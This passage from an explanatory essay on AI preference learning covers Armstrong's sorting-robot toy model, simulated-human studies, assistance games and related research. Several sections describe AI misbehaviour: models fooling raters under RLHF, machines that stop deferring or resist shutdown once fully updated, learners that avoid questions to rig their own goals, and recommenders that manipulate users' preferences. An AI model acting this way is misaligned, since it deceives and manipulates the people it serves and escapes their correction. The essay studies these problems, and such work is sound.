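A blegg at the start of the belt is therefore worth 2 more than a blegg on the floor, although the robot has no such preference. Armstrong points out that common sense would never make these values positive. The default also halves the penalty for losing a blegg, which would be 4 if the first square were worth the same as the floor.

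In practice this makes little difference, because the robot can lift objects off the belt while they are still in the room. The values matter only for objects that leave and for those still on the belt after 1,000 steps. But if the robot is standing by the start of the belt on the last step, holding a blegg, it would do better to put the blegg back on the belt than on the floor, purely because of a convention about averages.

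### Applying the robot's meta-preferences

Armstrong gives the robot two meta-preferences about sorting. One is that only preferences involving the bins should matter. Meta-preferences act on the weights of the underlying preferences, and the two preferences that don't involve bins have weights of 2 and 1. This meta-preference is weak, but it cancels both weights and so removes all the belt values, which range from +2 to −4.44.

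Armstrong jokes that the robot finds those values as ugly as the reader does. The repair is convenient, though, because he chose the meta-preference himself. It also removes a reasonable preference. The robot now minds a rube leaving the room only because it loses the chance to put the rube in a bin, and it doesn't mind at all if it couldn't have reached the bin in time.

The other meta-preference is that rubes and bleggs should be treated alike. It has weight 1, so it moves each weight by 1 towards its counterpart. The rube weights fall to 19, 11 and 11, and the blegg weights rise to 18, 10 and 10. Each pair started 3 apart, so a meta-preference of weight 1½ would have made them equal.

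The robot could also have a meta-preference about the synthesis. In Armstrong's example, uncertain preferences should count for less, so he subtracts each weight's standard deviation from the weight. Standard deviations of 1 for the bin-to-bin comparison and 2 for the comparisons with the floor reproduce his published result. The same formula gives the value of a correctly sorted object at every stage.

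| | Rube weights | Value of a sorted rube | Blegg weights | Value of a sorted blegg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First synthesis | 20, 12, 12 | 10.46 | 17, 9, 9 | 8.60 |
| After "treat both alike" | 19, 11, 11 | 9.84 | 18, 10, 10 | 9.22 |
| After subtracting uncertainty | 18, 9, 9 | 9.00 | 17, 8, 8 | 8.40 |

In the last row, the contradiction about rubes disappears because 9 + 9 = 18, but this is a coincidence. Subtracting uncertainty does not generally make preferences consistent, and for bleggs it leaves 17 on one side and 16 on the other.

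At every stage the robot puts rubes in the rube bin and bleggs in the blegg bin. The changes affect its behaviour only when it has to choose between rubes and bleggs. Suppose five rubes and six bleggs are on the floor, and it has time to sort only one kind. With the values from the first synthesis, it sorts the rubes, which are worth 52.3 in total against 51.6 for the bleggs. Once it treats the two kinds more alike, it sorts the bleggs, which are then worth 55.3 against 49.2 for the rubes.

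Armstrong combines the utility function from the meta-preference about uncertainty with the earlier one. Their shares depend on the weight of this meta-preference and on a default weight for the standard method. Only relative weights matter for ordinary meta-preferences, but here somebody has to choose the default weight, because the robot's preferences don't determine it.

### A second robot

To illustrate identity preferences, Armstrong adds another robot that does the same work. If asked beforehand, the original robot doesn't care which of them sorts an object, so its utility function would count both robots' results equally.

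Once work begins, the robot wants to do at least as well as its partner. It strongly favours its own sorting while it is behind, but after it catches up, it doesn't mind which of them does the rest. The minimum of the robot's own total and the average of both totals can express this preference. When the robot is behind, its own total is smaller, so only its own work raises the minimum. When it is ahead, the average is smaller, and either robot's work raises it equally.

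Armstrong assumes the robot isn't quite so strict and uses the smoothed minimum instead. With λ = 1, a small gain is then worth the following per point.

| Own total | Partner's total | A gain by the robot itself | A gain by its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

The robot's preferences before and during the work lead to different utility functions, and the synthesis must use one or the other. Armstrong suggests that the robot may have a meta-preference for following whatever it will want later. It may expect to want both robots counted equally, because it doesn't realise how competitive it will become. With this mistake corrected, the synthesis would use the smoothed minimum.

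That works well for a robot whose future feelings Armstrong has written down. With a person, it is harder to tell whether the earlier view was ignorant or wise. Someone who plans to be pleased if her team does well, then finds that she hates being outdone by a colleague, may prefer to be guided by the plan. The shopper may also prefer the earlier plan, but a synthesis that always favoured later preferences would favour the biscuits. Armstrong proposes consulting the person's meta-preferences, but concedes that the method needs a default when there are none.

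### Smaller models of the same problem

Armstrong built up to the robot through a series of smaller models. In one of them, a hundred people live in a world where more smiling is better, except that it becomes creepy when almost everyone smiles. If n people are smiling, the two preferences give the utility functions

U₁ = 2n − 100 and U₂ = 2 × min(94 − n, 0).

U₁ rises steadily with the number of smiles. U₂ is 0 up to 94 smiles, then falls by 2 for each additional smile. This model uses the adding-up rule that Armstrong later abandoned, so he must first put the two functions on a common scale. He divides each by the difference between its best value and its average value, which is 100 for U₁ and 42/101 (about 0.42) for U₂.

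As a result, the dislike of creepiness has a very strong effect in the few worlds where it applies. With equal weights, each smile up to the 94th adds 0.02 and each one after that subtracts a net 4.8 or so, so the best world has 94 smiles. It would still have 94 if the dislike of creepiness had only a 200th of the weight of the liking for smiles. Everyone smiles in the best world only if the dislike has less than about a 240th of the liking's weight.

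Armstrong then reverses both preferences, so that smiles are bad but smiling by nearly everyone is good. With equal weights, the best world now has no smiles, and the preference for universal smiling prevails only if it has almost twice the weight of the other. He defends this asymmetry on the grounds that a preference that only rules out a few terrible worlds can be satisfied with little effect on other preferences, whereas satisfying one that accepts only a few special worlds leaves the others almost no influence on the outcome.

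That is a reasonable principle for a compromise, but it comes from the choice of scale rather than from anything the imagined person thinks. Armstrong says the proper approach would be to ask *why* universal smiling seems creepy to her. If she fears that something unnatural is making everyone smile, a world where everyone has good reason to smile might not trouble her.

*Toy model piece #3* has a similar difficulty. Armstrong wants the synthesis to prefer worlds fairly close to the present one over strange, distant worlds. In his example, the person's preferences rank five nearby worlds above the distant ones and five below. An explicit penalty for distance moves all the nearby worlds above the distant ones, but the worst of them is only slightly above. He concludes that designers would have to set such penalties carefully, perhaps on a different scale, because the penalty is part of the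 method rather than anyone's actual preference.

Another model in the series, on rationality, uses almost no mathematics. When two preferences conflict, the investigator explains the conflict to the person and asks her to settle it. If she reaches the same verdict whenever she hears most of the relevant arguments, that verdict is a strong candidate for her rational preference. If it changes with the order of the evidence or the time she has to think, it should count for much less. Armstrong expects that people like him would each give mostly consistent answers about whether saving more lives should dominate medical decisions, but wildly inconsistent ones about population ethics.

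For the sorting robot, this would mean pointing out that 12 + 12 isn't 20 and asking which figure to change. The robot might reply that it had underestimated the gap between the bins. The energy rule doesn't include this step. But Armstrong doesn't automatically give the considered verdict priority, because people don't always give up a view when they can't find the flaw in an argument against it, and he thinks they shouldn't always have to. The verdict dominates only if the person puts great weight on her own rationality.

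### What the exercise can show

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who edited the Alignment Newsletter, called the sorting robot a nice illustration of a very abstract algorithm and said he would love more people to illustrate their algorithms this way. Working through the example also uncovered faults. While building up to the full model, Armstrong found that adding up preferences could rank outcomes wrongly, and replaced that rule. The bleggs on the belt then revealed an unjustified default, which gave unconnected classes the same average. This problem is easier to notice in the example, where a blegg comes out better on the belt than on the floor, than in the abstract description.

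However, Armstrong supplied most of the hard parts of the problem by hand. He assumes that the robot's symbols already refer to the right objects. That would be a substantial assumption in Yudkowsky's factory, because a sorter who says "blegg" might mean a blue egg or an object containing vanadium, and about one blue egg in fifty has no vanadium. Armstrong also invents small differences between phrasings and between floor squares, then stipulates that machine learning will classify them as unimportant. He acknowledges that this part of the example would benefit most from a real trained agent.

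The weights are also invented, and the investigator learns them from answers to questions, which Armstrong himself considers fallible. Charlie Steiner found the toy model "really handy" but thought that models of humans need exactly one more level of indirection. A model built from survey answers, for instance, will miss mistakes that the respondents don't know they are making, such as using a scale inconsistently when some things matter thousands of times more than others. With too many levels, the model may predict the world correctly but contain nothing that anyone could identify as a desire. Steiner wanted a model that could learn about people's difficulties with surveys from other kinds of data.

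His objection changes how to read the robot's contradiction. Suppose its true values are 12 for a rube in the right bin and −12 for one in the wrong bin, but it understates large differences, so it reports the gap of 24 as 20. Then its preferences are consistent, and it only misreports the difference between them. The energy rule would still give 10.46, about 13% too low. Averaging makes sense when the conflict is real or the noise is random, but here it would be correct to discard the answer of 20.

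The example could not reveal that mistake, because the robot has no true utility function to compare with the answer. Armstrong could only judge whether the results looked reasonable. That was enough to catch the odd belt values, but nobody has an intuition about whether a sorted rube should be worth 10.46 or 12. A stricter test would give the robot a hidden utility function, generate inconsistent answers from it and check how much of the function the synthesis recovered. The result would still depend on the experimenter's assumptions about how the errors arise.

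Philosophers of science disagree about how much any toy model can explain. *Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) distinguishes *embedded* toy models, which rest on a well-tested theory, from *autonomous* ones, which don't. A model of the Earth orbiting the Sun with no other planets is embedded in Newton's mechanics, so physicists know what the simplification leaves out and how to add it back. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is autonomous. Two groups of agents live on a grid, and each agent moves if fewer than about 30% of its neighbours belong to its own group. The grid becomes segregated after a few rounds, even though no agent prefers segregation.

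Schelling's model shows that segregation *could* arise without strong prejudice. Reutlinger and colleagues call this how-possibly understanding. The model doesn't establish that segregation arose this way in Chicago, where income and education may also have played a part. Nguyen (2020) is more generous in *It's not a game*, arguing that toy models can represent the world as accurately as complex ones if people interpret them properly, as less precise but more general claims.

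Armstrong's robot is an autonomous toy model, since there is no well-tested theory of how people's partial preferences fit together. Even on Nguyen's view, it supports only a modest general claim, that a method like this can merge slightly inconsistent preferences with known weights without distorting them much. The mathematics of least squares already guaranteed most of that. Schelling's result surprised people because his agents' rule didn't mention segregation. Armstrong's is less surprising, because a robot that mostly prefers rubes in the rube bin was bound to get a utility function that favors putting them there.

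The robot makes more sense as a tool for testing ideas. Luczak (2017), in *Talk about toy models*, argues that toy models can serve important purposes without representing anything, and Gelfert's *Probing Possibilities* describes them as a way to explore what is possible. A programmer might run new software on a tiny example for much the same reason. Absurd output means something is wrong with the program, but sensible output is only weak evidence that the program will handle real data well.

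### Replacing the robot with a trained agent

Armstrong would have preferred to start with an agent from the machine learning literature that used several overlapping and slightly contradictory models, but he couldn't find one transparent enough. He hoped somebody would later replace his robot with such an agent. Researchers have since tried parts of the procedure on trained systems, but nobody appears to have run all of it, from partial preferences through meta-preferences to a finished utility function.

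In *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, Wichers (2020) looked inside a trained agent's network for the preferences of a simulated human, rather than the agent's own. The agent earned reward by collecting apples in a simple grid world. If it took too many, the human became angry and started taking them back. The agent could scare the human off with an electric fence, but the fence reduced its reward at every step, so the agent had to anticipate when the human was about to become angry.

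Wichers then trained a classifier to judge from the agent's internal activations whether the human was content, using only 50 labelled examples. He scored it by AUC, the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen contented case above a randomly chosen discontented one, so guessing scores 0.5. The classifier scored 0.93, compared with 0.80 for one given only the image of the grid. A classifier using a single activation scored 0.88. When the human's anger carried no penalty for the agent, the agent's activations were no more useful than the image, which suggests that the agent had learned about the human because it needed to.

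The result didn't carry over to a harder setting. In *Extraction of human preferences*, Wichers, Volpato and colleagues (2021) tried again in an environment based on the video game *Doom*, where the classifier had to tell whether a monster, standing in for the human, was attacking the agent or a marine. With 50 examples, methods using the agent's network did no better than a classifier trained on the screen alone, and the team stopped the project. In reply to a reader, one member agreed that some preferences are too easy to read from the surroundings and others too hard for the agent to learn, and said the team had chosen its test cases mostly by intuition. So the failure may reflect a poor choice of preference as much as a flaw in the idea.

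Language models are closer to what Armstrong wanted, because they have preferences of a sort and can answer any number of short hypothetical questions. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) had models choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility function to their choices. Each outcome gets an average utility and a variance, which allows for inconsistent answers. Armstrong's robot has similar numbers, but for comparisons instead of outcomes. Larger models had fewer circular preferences and chose more confidently across a wide range of outcomes, so a single utility function described them better.

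Fits of this kind can be very accurate. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested seven language models on choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic. But the paper also reports a gap between these utilities and how the models behave elsewhere. This is a form of Steiner's worry, because a function can summarise an agent's answers almost perfectly without driving its actions.

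*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) looks inside the network, as Armstrong's definition requires. The researchers had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to complete, and fitted utilities to the choices. They then trained a linear probe to predict those utilities from the models' internal activations, and evaluated it on separate tasks. They also tested whether pushing the activations along the probe's direction would change the models' choices. An internal quantity that both predicts and alters choices is a better candidate for a preference than a pattern in the answers alone. However, this quantity is a single overall score for each task, not a partial preference.

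*Full toy model for preference learning* imagines an investigator who asks every question in many phrasings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) does this with language models by presenting each pair of items in both orders and under several versions of the prompt, labeling the items with random letters, and repeating each question many times. Armstrong expected the differences between phrasings to be mostly noise that machine learning could average away. The 2026 paper finds that several underlying orderings predict the models' choices better than one does, so some of the models' apparent inconsistency has a structure that a single utility function would not capture.

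## Tests on simulated people whose goals are known

Armstrong's sorting robot had no true utility function to check his answer against. Researchers can avoid this problem by simulating a person. They write a goal and a flaw into a program, such as wanting a healthy lunch but giving in too easily to temptation, and let the program act. They then give a learning method only the program's behaviour and compare the goal the method infers with the one they wrote.

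Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give two reasons for not using volunteers. Experimenters can't choose a volunteer's biases, and they can't score the method's answer without knowing what she really wants. They would have to infer that from her behaviour or statements, and if they misjudged her biases, the same mistake could distort both the method's answer and the answer used to check it.

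These tests are most informative when a method fails. If it can't recover the goal of a simple program that the experimenter fully understands, it is unlikely to do better with a person. Success is weaker evidence because it shows only that the method can handle the flaw the experimenter built into the program, which real people may not have.

### The walk to lunch

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) simulated people looking for lunch on a small grid of streets. The streets contain a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop, and the shortest route to the café passes a doughnut shop.

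The simulated diners discount the future *hyperbolically*. A reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1, a vegetarian meal is worth 10 and a doughnut is worth 4. At the start, the café is 8 steps away and the doughnut shop on the way is 5 steps away. The meal counts for 10/9 = 1.11 and the doughnut for 4/6 = 0.67, so the diner sets off for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut counts for its full 4 and the meal, still 3 steps away, counts for only 10/4 = 2.5, so she goes in.

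Evans and colleagues call this diner *naive* because she doesn't foresee her change of mind. A *sophisticated* diner has the same tastes and impatience but knows she would give in at the door. Suppose she can also reach the café in 10 steps by a route that avoids temptation, and the nearer doughnut shop is 4 steps away. The meal then counts for 10/11 = 0.91 and the doughnut for 4/5 = 0.8, so she takes the detour. Without the detour she would go straight to the nearer doughnut shop, since she would end up eating a doughnut anyway.

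The learning method compares many possible diners, who differ in their tastes, beliefs, impatience and randomness, and in whether they are naive or sophisticated. It uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each one is, given the route. From the naive diner's route, it infers that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not so much more that she could have walked past the doughnut shop.

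A person's route may also reflect a false belief. If the noodle shop is closed, a diner who takes the long way round to the café may be avoiding doughnuts, or she may have been heading for noodles without knowing about the closure. The method gives some probability to both explanations because one walk isn't enough to tell them apart.

In one example, a diner chooses doughnuts on two walks and the café on one. The method gave a 59% probability that she prefers the café. A version that allowed only for random mistakes inferred that she prefers doughnuts, and treated her trip to the café as noise. Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 54% thought she preferred the café.

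The margin of error on that 54% was 7 points, so the volunteers may have been evenly split. The experiment also checked the method against human judgments instead of a hidden goal. Evans and colleagues justify this by saying that people are good at telling what others want in simple everyday settings, and they call for a different standard in harder ones. So the result suggests that a machine can reproduce some of the assumptions people make about each other, whether or not those assumptions are correct.

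### Learning the bias from data

Evans and colleagues had to list the possible flaws in advance. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to have a neural network learn the flaw instead. Their network acts as the planner, taking a map and a reward function and producing a policy. The researchers could adjust the network until it reproduced a person's behaviour, then hold it fixed and search for the rewards that best explained her behaviour on other maps.

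Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules this out without further assumptions, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks. That assumption still allows her goals to be the exact reverse of what they seem, so they also tried assuming either that she is close to optimal or that the researchers already know what she wants in some of the tasks.

Both methods were tested on simulated people walking around 14-by-14 grids, in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. There were twelve kinds of people: an optimal planner, five with biases such as impatience or overconfidence, and a noisy version of each. Every method received 8,000 policies. The version with known goals was given the rewards for 7,000 of these and had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000. The version that assumed near-optimality first trained its network to imitate an optimal planner,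 then adjusted the network's planning and its estimate of the rewards together.

Each method was scored by planning perfectly for the rewards it recovered. The scores below show how much reward those plans earned under the person's true goal, as a percentage of the maximum possible. The first four methods use the same type of network, and the last uses an exact planning calculation.

| Simulated person | Assume she is optimal | Assume random mistakes only | Learn bias, some goals known | Learn bias, near-optimal start | Exact planner, assume optimal |
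|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Noisy | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Naive and noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

Among the methods that used a network, learning the bias did better on average than assuming one. But the network only approximates planning, and the exact planner did better on the naive person than either learning method, even though it wrongly assumed she was optimal. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning was much larger than the gain from learning the bias.

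Their scores favour learning somewhat more than that. The exact planner did very badly when the simulated people were noisy, as real people are, and its average score was lower than that of either learning method. An exact planner that allowed for noise might have beaten them all, but the published scores don't include one.

Without the near-optimal start, the method recovered rewards that earned only 2.6% of the maximum. Yet on new maps with the walls moved, this version predicted 72% of the optimal person's actions, compared with 64% for the version with the near-optimal start. Armstrong and Mindermann had identified this danger, that a model can predict behaviour well while getting the person's rewards wrong.

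Shah and colleagues admit that they make a very strong assumption when they treat a person's biases as the same across tasks. A person may plan her pension carefully but buy biscuits badly, so a machine that learned how she plans from her pension decisions would misinterpret her biscuit purchases.

### Mistakes that reveal more

A biased person might seem bound to reveal less about her goals than a rational one. Chan and colleagues tested this by giving the machine a correct model of each person's flaw. They started from the Bellman equation, the standard formula for the value V of being in a state s:

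V(s) = max over a of E[r + γV(s′)].

The value of a state is the expected immediate reward from the best action, plus the discounted value of the next state. Replacing the best action in this formula with a noisy choice makes the simulated person err at random, inflating the chances of good outcomes makes them optimistic, and lowering the discount factor γ makes them short-sighted.

One test used a simulated driver who could merge into a gap between two cars. A driver who plans far ahead merges and stays in lane, however much she cares about speed. A short-sighted driver also merges if she cares little about speed, but if she cares a lot, she tries to overtake by going off the road. An observer can therefore tell whether the short-sighted driver cares a lot about speed, but can't tell this about the driver who plans ahead.

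The driver had one of four possible goals, so a machine that identified her goal with certainty would gain ln 4 = 1.386 units of information. Her behaviour provided 0.004 units when she planned seven steps ahead and 0.696 units when she planned three steps ahead, which is about as much as the answer to one yes-or-no question.

The pattern also appeared in 20 small, randomly generated environments. At some strength, every flaw except a distorted sense of gains and losses made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality did. Random mistakes can help because how often someone makes them reveals how strong her preference is, as with the thrillers and comedies.

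The benefit depends on the machine knowing how the person's choices are biased. When it treated a biased person as someone who makes random mistakes, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because she hasn't noticed a larger one further away. A machine that assumes her mistakes are random will infer that the two rewards are worth about the same to her.

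Modelling the right type of flaw, even at the wrong strength, often worked much better than assuming that mistakes were random. This is more encouraging than the misspecification theorems, which concern the worst case. But Chan and colleagues knew the type of flaw because they had chosen it. A machine observing a real shopper would first have to find out whether she buys biscuits because she is impatient, because she is misinformed or because she likes them.

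### Several values and their weights

Most of these simulated people have a single reward function. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead give each one several values, and try to learn both what each value means in practice and how much it matters to that person. Her total reward is a weighted sum,

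R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …,

where each R measures how well an action serves one value and each w is the importance she gives it. The researchers supply the names of the values, and the machine learns the rest from demonstrations and from comparisons between courses of action.

The tests use two simulated settings, one with firefighters and one with drivers choosing routes on a road network modelled on Shanghai's. In the firefighter setting, the harder task is learning what the values mean. The driver setting is difficult because the values are correlated. If the fastest routes were nearly always the cheapest, for example, a driver who cared mainly about time and one who cared mainly about money would make nearly the same choices. The weights they gave to time and money would matter only on the few trips where the faster route cost more, so a machine would need data from those trips to learn the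 weights.

This is closer to Armstrong's proposal than a single reward function is, since it gives separate concerns their own weights. But it also assumes that people add up their values. Armstrong suspects that most people refuse to let any one value fall too low, and the formula would not fit such people.

### Learning by helping

In the methods described so far, the machine watches a person first and acts on her behalf later. In an *assistance game*, the person and the machine act together and share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with a range of possible goals and narrows that range as it works. Researchers proposed versions of this in 2014 and 2016, and called the later one cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

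A small calculation shows why such a machine would ask questions. Suppose it must either buy date syrup or leave it on the shelf. The right choice is worth 1 to the shopper, the wrong one is worth −1, and asking subtracts 0.1 because it takes up her time. If the machine assigns a 60% probability to her wanting the syrup, buying it is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. Asking leads to the right choice and is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so a machine that maximizes the shared reward will ask without a separate rule telling it to.

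Chatbot developers more often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which trains a model to produce responses that people rate highly. Such a model can earn more reward by fooling the people who rate it. In an assistance game, fooling the person earns no reward, because the reward depends on her actual goal, not her opinion of the result.

Until recently, researchers had tried assistance games only in tiny worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistance game in the video game Minecraft, where an assistant that hasn't seen the plan helps someone build a house. The space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, each one of ten types, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Each correct action earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1.

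To train the assistant, they first needed a simulated builder. They recorded five people building houses and compared eight simulated builders with the recordings. Four of the simulated builders are shown below. A lower prediction error means the simulated builder better predicted what people did next.

| Builder | Prediction error | Share of house finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to pursue the goal, with some noise | 12.23 | 99% |
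| Trained to pursue the goal by planning ahead | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitates the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates the recordings and plans ahead | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | | 80% |

Few studies check so directly whether simulated people resemble real ones. The first builder approximates Boltzmann rationality, the model of human behaviour researchers use most often. It was the worst at predicting what people did and was far too quick, so an assistant trained with such a builder would learn to help someone who behaves unlike real people. Laidlaw and colleagues instead chose the builder that both imitates and plans.

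A standard training method, PPO, failed to produce a useful assistant. Even the best version contributed only 7% of the house. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses about the house were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own actions helped slightly, but the researchers warned that this could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building.

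The paper's method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of moves, then picks a promising one. With the chosen simulated builder, the assistant built 26% of the house and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built about 3% of the house and saved the builder almost no actions.

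Real participants then built the same house several times: alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with an expert human helper. They rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they worked alone. The assistant also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

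This is good evidence that an assistance game can work with real people on a task of some complexity. But the participants didn't choose what to build. The experimenters gave each of them a complete plan, displayed as a transparent blueprint over the game, so nobody had conflicting goals or had to decide halfway through whether they wanted a chimney. The experiment therefore didn't test the hard part of value learning, which is inferring what people want when their goals conflict or are incomplete.

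### Fully updated deference

Some researchers hope that assistance games could also keep very capable machines under control. Laidlaw and colleagues cite Stuart Russell, one of their co-authors, who has argued that these games could be central to solving that problem. A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them correct it or switch it off, since their wish to do so is evidence that it has made a mistake.

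Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that this reason disappears once the machine has learned everything it can from people. He called this the problem of *fully updated deference*. In the date syrup example, a machine that is 97% sure gains 0.94 by acting and 0.9 by asking, so it stops asking. A machine that is only 60% sure would also stop asking if it had worked out that the shopper would give the same answer whatever she wanted. Asking would lower its payoff by 0.1, and the machine would learn nothing. Even if she told it to stop, it would have expected that answer and would have no reason to change its mind.

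Defenders of assistance games reply that a machine that has correctly learned what a person wants no longer needs to defer to her, because it will do what she would have told it to do. If it has learned the wrong thing, her attempt to stop it should contradict its predictions and make it less confident, provided that its designers gave it a wide enough range of possible goals to consider. They add that people keep changing, so the machine should always have more to learn.

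The reply works only if the machine is right about how her behaviour relates to her goals. If it wrongly assumed that shoppers say "stop" out of habit, it would expect to hear the word, and more data of the same kind wouldn't correct the assumption. None of the simulations above tests this danger properly. Chan and colleagues' machine always had the true goal on its list, and every house in the Minecraft experiment was one the assistant could represent. A harder test would give the simulated person a goal the machine had ruled out, then have that person try to switch the machine off.

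Designers could also make deference part of the machine's goal instead of a result of its uncertainty. Along these lines, Paul Christiano has suggested that a machine could learn that people want to stay in control. The machine would then keep deferring after it finished learning, although this would still depend on it having learned correctly what staying in control means.

### Learners that choose what to learn

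In an assistance game the person's goal is fixed, so the machine can't improve its score by changing it. Other learners treat whatever they end up learning as the goal, so they may be able to improve their score by influencing what they learn. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and accepts the first answer as final.

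Being a banker is the easier goal and earns 10, while being a doctor earns 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child asks the mother, because that leads to the goal worth 10. The child would still ask her if doing so lost 1 point, since 9 is more than 1. Yet that choice is worse under both goals, because avoiding the mother would score 10 instead of 9 under the banker goal and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor goal.

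Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the learner's actions can change which reward function it should expect to learn, on average. The process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts the learner can discover but not alter. For example, if the parents always agree, asking either of them reveals what they both think.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable one can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program's goal is for white or black to win, and the program is assigned the side it is meant to help. Before the toss, it can swap the two goals without swapping the sides, so that its goal will be for its own side to lose. Each goal still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But the program will make the swap, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

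The researchers then trained simple agents on a grid containing both parents, money for a banker and a stethoscope for a doctor. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1. An agent that asked nobody gave each career equal weight. They calculated the true scores by treating the mother's answer as correct.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Score by its own count | True score | True score of the corrected learner |
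|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Any combination, all equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the ordinary learner wastes time asking a question when it already has the answer. In the second, it avoids asking because it can predict that the answer will be unfavorable. A shopping assistant with the second fault might stop asking about sugar once it could predict that the answer would make its job harder.

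The corrected learner pursues the goal it would have learned if it had followed a fixed default policy, which here meant going straight to the mother. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling a machine to maximise whatever people would have written in an envelope if they had never switched it on. The machine can still write its own message, but it learns nothing by doing so about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

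This removes the learner's incentive to rig what it learns, but designers have to choose the default policy and define terms such as "asking" and "parent" in advance. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Fully protecting a learner from its own influence therefore makes it harder for users to correct. Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals offer weaker protection because they limit how much questions can influence a person but don't remove the learner's reason to influence her.

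### Which version of a person to serve

People change even without any rigging. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later asks it for fast food. An assistant that aims to maximise her future satisfaction may do best by soothing her worries about her health until she is happy with her diet. She would then be truly satisfied, though this outcome might have horrified her earlier self.

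Carroll and colleagues model this by giving a person a different reward function for each state of mind and letting the machine's actions affect which state comes next. In their main example, the machine can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob scores this at −100 the first time, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores it at +100 each time. If the machine adds up his scores as they occur, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. Any machine that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him.

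Planning only one step ahead would prevent this but cause other problems. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click will choose clickbait, because its objective leaves out the trust it loses later. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning horizon is safe in general.

They then compared eight definitions of what it means to serve someone whose preferences change.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
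|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The machine gains by making her easier to please |
| The person at the end | Any influence is acceptable if she approves afterwards |
| The person at the start | Her first preferences can become locked in |
| The person she would have become without the machine | It can't help her improve on that, and may still influence her badly |
| The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | The machine can often do nothing |
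| The person now, looking one step ahead | It may choose clickbait, and it is less capable |
| One version that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to decide which version that is |
| Every version she could become | The machine may act only if all of them agree, so it often does nothing |

Serving the preferences a person starts with can make them unhappy. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A machine that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he scores every day of it at −10.

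The last definition, the researchers' own, allows influence only when every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as what would have happened if the machine had done nothing. That would permit a tutor whom a student would welcome both before and after being educated. But Bob's two versions disagree completely, so the machine can do nothing. Each of the eight definitions either permits some influence that people would object to or makes the machine too cautious to be useful.

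Carroll and colleagues reached this result using simple examples with invented people, but that simplicity doesn't weaken it much. They gave the machine every reward function and the exact effects of its actions on them. Real machines would have to learn all of this, so they would face the same choice with less information. Studies of people and of real products are needed to show how often people's earlier and later selves disagree so sharply, and how easily a machine can change people's preferences, because the examples don't show either.

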